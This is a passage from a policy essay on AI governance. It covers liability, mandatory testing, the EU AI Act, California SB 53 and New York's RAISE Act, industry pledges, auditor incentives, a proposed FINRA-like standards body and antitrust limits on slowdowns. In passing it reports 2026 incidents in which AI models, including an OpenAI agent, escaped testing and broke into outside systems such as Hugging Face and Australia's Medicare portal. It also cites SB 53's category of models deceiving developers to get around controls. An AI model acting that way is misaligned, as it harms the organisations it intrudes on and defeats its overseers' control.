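The directive would do little about the break-ins of 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A model still in internal testing may also fall outside the directive, because it has probably not reached the market. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in ordinary negligence claims, including claims by businesses. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

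National courts can be strict with AI developers. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own statements.

Insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced clauses that insurers can add to general business policies from January 2026 to exclude harm arising from generative AI. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much cover as they want. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, which would pay for at most 1% of the hypothetical $30 billion accident.

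## What do mandatory testing and disclosure add?

A court can award damages only after an accident, when the developer may have too little money to pay them. A law can instead require a precaution and fine any company that skips it, even if nobody has been harmed. Strict liability would persuade the invented developer to buy the $200 million safeguards only if it expected to pay at least $20 billion after an accident, and it expects to pay $5 billion. But skipping the safeguards saves it a net $150 million a year. If an inspector checked every year, a fine slightly above that amount would be enough to persuade it to buy them, and the developer could afford to pay the fine.

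Rules set in advance can also produce information. Lawsuits reveal facts only about accidents that someone sues over, and settlements often keep those facts private. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that early cyber insurance mostly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report those breaches, which gave insurers some figures. Congress passed a broader reporting law in 2022, but Schwarcz and Wolff think the reporting could have started twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data. An AI developer has little reason to publish accident data alone, since it would suffer the embarrassment while its rivals, insurers and governments shared the benefit.

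### Testing and liability together

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models how these tools combine. In the model, a single developer decides how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer can sell the system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first, which reveals exactly how much harm the system does.

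The developer has a monopoly, so its price captures everything the system is worth to users. But it suffers the side effects only as one member of a large population. If the system is worth u to each user, does φ² of harm to each person and reaches N people, society gains from a release only if

φ² ≤ u/(N + 1)

The developer will release it whenever φ² ≤ u. A developer with a million users would tolerate about a million times as much harm as society would.

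If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would make the right choices about novelty, testing and release without any other rule. It may not when it can't lose more than its revenue. In an invented example, a product would earn $10 billion and has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Selling it untested would do $20 billion of harm on average, twice what it would earn. But the developer's liability stops at $10 billion, so it expects to pay $1 billion in damages and keep $9 billion. If it voluntarily tested the product and sold it only if it proved harmless, it would still make $9 billion on average, but later, so it skips the test.

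| Rules | What the developer does | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| Capped liability only | Sells the product untested | Loses $10bn |
| Mandatory testing only | Tests the product, then sells it whatever the result | Loses $10bn |
| Both | Tests the product and sells it only if it is harmless | Gains $9bn |

Capped liability works after the test because the developer then knows that a harmful product would cost it every dollar it earned. Before the test, the developer doesn't know whether the product is harmful, and other people would bear most of the loss if it is.

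A regulator could also read the test results and decide whether to allow the product. Guerreiro and colleagues find that approval alone isn't enough, because developers would pay nothing for the smaller harms of approved products and so would still choose projects that were too risky. Mandatory testing combined with capped liability gives the best possible result whenever testing is worthwhile, and developers don't have to wait for permission. But testing delays some products that were safe enough to release at once.

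The theoretical model fits an ordinary consumer product better than a frontier AI model. In it, harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial is nearly harmless. But the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing AI models or using them internally. If an AI model can escape, the trial itself can cause the accident, so developers would need secure test environments as well as tests.

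### If developers are too optimistic

Full liability works in that model only because the developer and society agree about the odds. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) dropped this assumption in a rewritten version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and reached a different conclusion. In the new model, developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

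In the product example, a developer that put the chance of disaster at 0.1% rather than 10% would expect to owe only $200 million, even with no cap on its liability. It would refuse any test that cost it much more than that in delayed sales.

The regulator could charge a tax in advance, equal to the harm it expects. But to get the right result, it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs and charge optimists more, which would give developers a reason to pretend to be worried.

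Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by limiting sales directly. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator allows a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to open the product to everyone or order its withdrawal. This rule works regardless of what the developer privately believes.

The new version also allows for trials that reveal nothing. The chance of learning something from a trial with μ users is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of that number has a 50% chance of revealing something. A bigger trial is more likely to reveal something but exposes more people, and the regulator generally chooses a smaller one than the developer would. But developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project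 Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

An important weakness of this case for approval is that every outcome in the model is measured by the regulator's estimate of the danger. If an overly fearful regulator kept useful products off the market, that would count as a success. Guerreiro and colleagues expect liability to work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. Disagreement about the risks of frontier AI is wide, which favours testing and approval, but nobody knows whether the optimists or the pessimists are right.

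### How a modest rule can strengthen liability

A company that could pay every claim may still take too little care, because it has to guess what a court will consider reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that a safety rule can correct this, and that the rule should usually require less care than would be best for society.

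In a working paper of the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) set out the reasoning. A company chooses its level of precaution, x, to minimise

C(x) + R(x)·A(x)

where C is the cost of the precaution, A is the average harm from accidents at that level, and R is the chance that a court would find the company negligent. Extra care reduces the harm and also makes a finding of negligence less likely. If the legal standard is very uncertain, a little more care barely changes the odds in court, and the company does too little. If the standard is almost certain, a little more care removes most of the risk of liability, so the company may do more than it should. Kolstad and colleagues' example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology with few precedents. Frontier AI is in a similar position.

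Suppose the hypothetical developer could pay the full $30 billion and already runs a basic safety test. Its lawyers estimate what a court would require, before and after a law makes that test compulsory.

| What a court might require | Chance before the law | Chance after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the basic test | 20% | 0% |
| The basic test | 40% | 50% |
| The $200m safeguards | 20% | 25% |
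| More than the safeguards | 20% | 25% |

Before the law, the developer has a 40% chance of losing in court without the safeguards and a 20% chance with them. Its expected damages are $240 million a year without them (40% of 2% of $30 billion) and $60 million with them. The safeguards would save $180 million but cost $200 million, so the developer doesn't buy them. After the law, its expected damages are $300 million without the safeguards and $75 million with them. The safeguards would now save $225 million, so the developer buys them, even though the law requires only a test that the developer was already running.

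This depends on how the company interprets the law. It might instead conclude that a lenient court would now accept the basic test. Its chances of losing would then stay at 40% and 20%, and its decision would not change. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this point, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, added a mild assumption to complete the argument. A minimum rule also does harm if companies already take too much care.

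Fatal accidents are another reason to combine liability with regulation. Damages can't fully compensate the victims, and *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases.

### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so they lack the second stage that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

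| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for models presumed most powerful (above 10²⁵ training calculations) | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ training calculations, with most duties only for those with over $500m in yearly revenue | Large developers, with similar thresholds |
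| Testing | Evaluate the most powerful models and reduce serious risks | Explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, and follow its own plan | Similar to California |
| Publication | A summary of the training data; safety documents go mainly to the regulator | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
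| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Start date | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Requests for information | No known fine | None, as the law has not started |

Only the EU law directly requires testing. Companies with the most powerful models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and a company that hasn't signed it must show compliance another way.

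California's law turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework or makes a misleading statement about those risks. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also requires regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, and it protects safety staff who report serious dangers.

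SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A developer must report, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so the law may not have required anyone to report them. Near misses like these would be some of the most useful data for insurers and regulators.

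In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The company denied this, and no penalty appears to have followed.

New York's law was originally tougher. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

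### Does the EU law cover a failed test?

The Commission's first major case may decide whether the AI Act applies to accidents during development. In October, its AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information about models that had broken into other organisations, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news story that relays an American report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

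Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, so a developer could argue that the exemption covers a model still being tested.

One possible reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase seems to describe planned trials better than accidental escapes. The exemption also might not protect a company whose model was already on sale when it escaped from a further test. The Act also requires companies with the most powerful models to reduce serious risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. A duty to reduce development risks would have little effect if it began only at release.

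Timing could also be an obstacle, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026 and the Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August. If the developers' arguments succeed, Europe's testing law will hardly cover the stage at which the year's best-known accidents happened.

### When breaking the law is cheap

Breaking a legal duty can cost a developer as little as breaking a pledge. To deter the hypothetical developer, the expected fine must exceed the $150 million a year it saves by not complying. With a 50% chance of getting caught, that means a fine of more than $300 million.

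Suppose the developer has a yearly turnover of $40 billion, and that each law clearly requires the safeguards.

| Law | Maximum fine | Average fine at a 50% chance | More than $150m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | $0.5m | No |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3m | $1.5m | No |
| EU AI Act | $1.2bn | $600m | Yes |

Under SB 53, the state would have to prove more than 300 separate violations to reach the necessary amount. Even that assumes the law requires the safeguards, but a Californian developer could leave them out of its framework.

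The $1 million cap on fines makes more sense for paperwork. Anyone can see that a report is missing, and if the report would have cost $500,000 to write, a $1 million fine is a good reason to write it. A small fine might have been enough to make the companies that missed the Seoul deadline publish their safety frameworks.

The European maximum is much larger, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. In 2023, Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, which was then a record under a European law that allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but was only a little over a quarter of the limit. At a quarter of the AI Act's limit, the hypothetical developer would owe $300 million, which would leave it indifferent between obeying and taking a 50% chance of getting caught. A smaller company with a turnover of $5 billion could owe at most $150 million, so the expected fine would match the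 savings only if the company were certain to get caught and pay the maximum.

A developer that breaks these laws risks more than a fine. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, which might cost the developer more than any fine. In the United States, courts often treat a broken safety law as evidence of negligence, so a violation that carries a $1 million fine could help a plaintiff win much more in damages. SB 53 caps only its own fines, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. But damages again depend on an accident occurring and on the company's ability to pay.

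British speed limits show how much enforcement can matter. In 1896, Parliament replaced its rules for road vehicles with a limit of 14 miles per hour, which it soon raised to 20. The economist John Quiggin recounts in *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) that drivers largely ignored the limit as cars became common among the upper class, and that the government scrapped it in 1931. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians or cyclists.

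In 1935 Britain set a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it with unmarked cars. Courts issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year, and road deaths fell by more than 10%. Enforcement probably wasn't the only cause, since Britain introduced compulsory driving tests and new pedestrian crossings at around the same time. Still, the earlier limit had been formally stricter and had done little.

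### The costs of regulating early

A regulator that knows less than the companies may require the wrong precaution. This is Shavell's main argument for liability, and it applies strongly to a technology that changes every few months. California avoids the problem by letting each developer write its own framework, but then the developer also decides how demanding the framework is. The EU sets a general duty to reduce risks and lets companies use what they know to choose the methods, but this also gives them more to argue about if the Commission accuses them of doing too little.

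Many compliance costs are fixed. If lawyers, tests and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales and 4% for one with $500 million. California's revenue threshold exempts small companies from most duties, but they can still build dangerous models.

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date as well. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models. Yet judging by its published figures, training it took only about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can still add a model below the EU's threshold to the stricter category, but only if someone notices the model first.

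Tests can become outdated just as quickly. A statute that required Anthropic's quick biology tests would have kept companies running them long after they stopped being informative. The EU avoids this by requiring state-of-the-art methods, but companies and regulators may disagree about which methods qualify.

Disclosure rules can discourage a company from looking for problems. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records has nothing to report. A law that punished companies for what they found, without requiring them to look, would discourage searches like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach.

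### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a minimum standard makes a product less safe. In the model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system and makes it somewhat safe. A second company then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each extra step costs more than the last.

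In the simplest version, the revenue equals the final level of safety. If the companies split it equally, the results are as follows. (The safety levels and profits are in the model's own units, and the rows use its formulas.)

| Minimum standard | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
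| 0.30 for the specialist only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the developer provides. If the developer cut its own safety work, the final product would be worse and bring in less money. But under a minimum standard of 0.40 for the specialist, the developer can do no safety work at all, because the specialist must still reach 0.40 to sell anything. The developer gives up a little revenue and saves the whole cost of its own work. The specialist does more and earns much less, and the final product is less safe than without the rule.

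With these figures, the rule backfires only if the standard is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on the standard, so nothing changes. Above it, the final product has to be safer than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists however the two companies share the revenue. The range is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

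They then solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies also choose how well the product performs. Standards again backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist and were just below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Balanced standards for both companies could raise both safety and profits, as in the last row of the table.

Both companies would prefer the outcome in that last row to having no rule, but they couldn't reach it with a promise. Once the developer had done its extra work, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it had promised. A binding standard prevents the specialist from cutting back, which gives both companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

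The model leaves out harm to bystanders and assumes that no company can sell a product that breaks the rule. It is also a poor argument against the three laws described here, because their main duties fall on the companies that build AI models. The danger is greater with proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, because a developer could then spend less on making its model safe, while a hospital using that model in diagnostic software might have to meet a safety standard.

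## Do pledges delay binding law or lead to it?

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which several of them had already promised to do. So pledges don't always prevent binding law, though they can delay it and influence its contents. European carmakers' 1998 pledge probably did both. It took the place of a law for about ten years, and the law that followed used the same measure of emissions and a similar target.

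### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

Few strict laws pass unless somebody campaigns for them, and campaigns are expensive. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model around that expense:

1. Companies decide how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to organise in support of a law.
3. If people organise, they and the companies lobby against each other, and the result determines how strict the law is.

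A company can avoid the lobbying contest by doing just enough of what a law would require that campaigning for the rest isn't worthwhile.

The invented developer's $200 million safeguards would prevent $300 million of harm a year. Suppose a campaign to make them compulsory costs the equivalent of $60 million a year and has a 50% chance of success. If the developer does nothing, the campaign is worth $90 million a year to the public on average (half of $300 million, minus the cost). If the developer voluntarily prevents $180 million of the harm, a law would prevent only another $120 million. Half of that is $60 million, which only covers the campaign's cost, so the public has no reason to start one.

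In general, the voluntary effort must prevent harm worth at least

V − F/p

where V is the yearly harm that the law would prevent, F is the cost of the campaign and p is its chance of success. To see what this costs the developer, suppose that the cost of precautions rises with the square of the harm they prevent, reaching $200 million for the full safeguards.

| Cost of the campaign | Public's average gain from campaigning if the developer does nothing | Harm the developer must prevent to stop the campaign | Cost to the developer |
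|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $130m | $260m | $150m |
| $60m | $90m | $180m | $72m |
| $140m | $10m | $20m | $0.9m |
| $160m | None | None | None |

A campaign would cost the developer $100 million on average, because the developer would have a 50% chance of having to buy the safeguards. It would therefore act voluntarily if running a campaign cost $60 million or $140 million. If running one cost only $20 million, the developer would rather risk being required by law to buy the safeguards.

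With a $60 million campaign, both sides gain from the voluntary effort. The public gets $180 million of protection instead of an average gain of $90 million, and the developer pays $72 million instead of $100 million. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off like this, after allowing for lobbying costs. With a $140 million campaign, the public gets only $20 million of protection. That is still better than campaigning, but only because the public could expect so little from a campaign.

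This result assumes that companies have taken the precautions before the public decides. If a company has only promised to take them, it can withdraw the promise after the campaign ends. Wildeford cites Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance after its employees protested against a military contract. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. If the invented developer did the same, the public would have given up a campaign worth $90 million a year for nothing.

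The model also assumes that the people at risk are the people who could campaign. But when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Australians had no vote in the country that regulates OpenAI.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on toxic chemical releases across US states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely a strict law was. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. This is decent evidence that political pressure changes what companies do, but weaker evidence that the cuts prevented laws. Companies in greener states may also have had greener customers and staff, which could explain some of the cuts.

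Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how companies and activists act strategically. In the model, a company facing a regulator cleans up voluntarily to prevent a law, while activists boycott it to make a law more likely. Without a regulator, activists boycott to get the voluntary clean-up itself. So whether safety campaigners should welcome a pledge depends partly on whether a law is a realistic alternative.

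### Do people stop asking for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affect three groups who might press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation charity. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

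The result for activists and officials is the most striking, since they should be harder to placate than the average voter. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies try to show they are solving the problem themselves, so that expensive regulation looks unnecessary. He suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, might help prevent a tax.

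The experiments measured what people wanted, not what legislatures do. But even a small effect on legislation could matter to a company. The hypothetical developer's $20 million pledge would pay for itself if it made a law that would cost the developer $1 billion two percentage points less likely, even if the pledge didn't reduce penalties after an accident.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, also found that people's support for a carbon tax fell when they heard about an easy alternative, enrolling households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Independent reports on what AI pledges achieve might therefore make the pledges less likely to delay a law, if people read the reports.

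Without Amazon and Microsoft, the Accord should reassure people less than a pledge from the whole industry would. It still seems to suit an administration that would rather not regulate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

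Three months after the 2023 pledge, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI since the pledge, but it is hard to blame the pledge for that, because Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law.

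### From company policy to statute

Wildeford describes how pledges can lead to law. First a company writes an internal policy, then a group of companies makes a joint promise to a government, and the practice spreads if it proves workable. If some companies still don't follow it, or if it is too weak, legislators can make it compulsory and add requirements. He compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before regulators turned many of them into rules.

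Safety frameworks have followed this path quite closely. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the Seoul pledge followed in May 2024, and California passed SB 53 in September 2025. In the bill's text, legislators noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Legislators could use the pledge as a tested model, and they had reason to act because some companies had fallen short.

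The process took a little over two years, compared with fourteen years between the European carmakers' pledge and the first fines. But the promise that became law was one of the least demanding. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, or to have outsiders test its models. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 stayed much closer to what the leading companies already did.

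Leading companies have less reason to fight a law that copies their existing practice, because it requires little change from them and makes their rivals do the same. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A pledge can therefore make a weak law easier to pass without helping a strong one, and may make the strong one harder to pass if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

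In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have let a company satisfy a binding law by joining a voluntary scheme. California did not adopt that general exemption.

Wildeford himself doubts there will be time for AI rules to develop in the usual way. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and industries often get their strictest laws after a disaster. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people. Society may not be able to learn this way if an AI system does irreversible harm everywhere at once.

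### Who pays the auditor?

The Accord may become easier to turn into law once its outside auditors have a few years' experience. For now, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Nobody outside the company can fine it for failing an audit, and the published terms don't require it to release the results.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays an auditor matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was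 above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

The factories in Gujarat faced a regulator who could shut them down, so honest audits there had consequences that audits under the Accord may not have. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is safe. But the conflict of interest is the same, because an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Developers could reduce that conflict cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

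### A FINRA for AI

A standards body could do that job. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules and licenses people who sell securities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

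Hassabis wanted federal supervision too. Under his plan, independent technical experts would review AI models, companies would provide the funding, and government laboratories would help design tests for cyber and biological dangers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (Kahn, 2026) also describes growing support, and Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that the White House was reviewing.

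Other companies objected. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The fullest account of what followed is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. It attributes the failure of a draft executive order to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

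OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

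This history is evidence against the simplest version of the insurance argument, at least for these three companies. A company that wanted self-regulation to avoid government supervision would be unlikely to have started by asking for supervision, though the three may still have preferred an industry-funded supervisor to something stricter. The argument fits Meta and Nvidia better. Their chief executives reportedly opposed the supervised body, then signed the Accord, which created no such body, five days after The Information's story.

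According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing pledges, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already runs some. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers were also unclear.

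| | FINRA | The Accord's auditors | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Each developer pays its own auditor | Presumably the members |
| Who can fine or expel | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC | Nobody | Not settled |
| What the public sees | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' records | Whatever the company chooses to release | Not settled |
| Can a company stay out? | Not if it deals with the public as a broker | Yes | Apparently |

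FINRA's power comes mostly from the last row. Federal law requires membership, so a broker that FINRA expels generally can't do business with the public. But a developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models. Even FINRA can't always expel a firm on its own. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

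Supervision does not guarantee vigilance either. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, although the SEC also missed it despite detailed warnings.

The AI body's limited membership is another problem. 李 reports that the planners didn't expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, although more capable models might come under the standards later. Going by Malhotra and colleagues' findings, a body with these gaps would do less to weaken support for a law. It would also do less for safety. Some people in the industry worried instead that the body would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety body that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, said that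 companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by setting up a new organisation.

### Why can't rivals simply agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements almost automatically, including agreements to restrict output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to train a model above a certain size before 2028, a court could easily treat that as an agreement to keep better products off the market.

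A concern for safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Punishing a company that broke the agreement would add to the legal risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly boycotted shops that sold copies of their work and fined members who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal, even if the copying was also illegal. In Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, pledges worked because developers who broke them were punished. If developers jointly cut off a violator's access to computing power, that punishment would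 look quite similar to the designers' boycott.

These rules guard against companies using cooperation on safety as a cover for delay, though they can seem perverse when the product is dangerous. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies had allegedly agreed that none would fit a new device until the others were ready. They settled without admitting it. An agreement to slow down AI might also slow down safety research, if a company that found a better safeguard had to wait for its rivals before using it.

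Each developer can still slow down on its own, and developers can generally share information about security flaws or develop testing standards together, as long as they don't use the process to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to vote against plastic conduit at a standards meeting. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust claim stand. A standard that happened to exclude open models could lead to a similar case.

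On September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treat the executives' public support for a slowdown as an unlawful agreement. The claim looks weak on the public record. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than evidence of competitors acting alike, and these companies have barely acted alike. None named a speed or a date, and OpenAI released a new flagship model two months later. But the suit may make executives more cautious about discussing specifics, which is probably its main effect on safety.

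In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both positions were reasonable, because the two were probably thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Competitors can usually share test methods legally, but not agree on a pace of development. An ordinary promise from the Justice Department not to sue also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from claiming three times their losses.

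Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has sponsored for national defence. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Nobody seems to have tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI. In November, most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

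The planned standards authority therefore lost legal protection as well as credibility when it lost federal oversight. Courts generally allow FINRA to discipline brokers because Congress gave it that job and the SEC supervises it. A private group of three AI companies that fined or boycotted a fourth would have no such protection. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the White House's AI task force. Stan lists him among those at the December 3 meeting where the companies agreed on their deadlines. His presence makes a federal case over those talks unlikely, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or a future chairman.

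### The laws that developers have proposed

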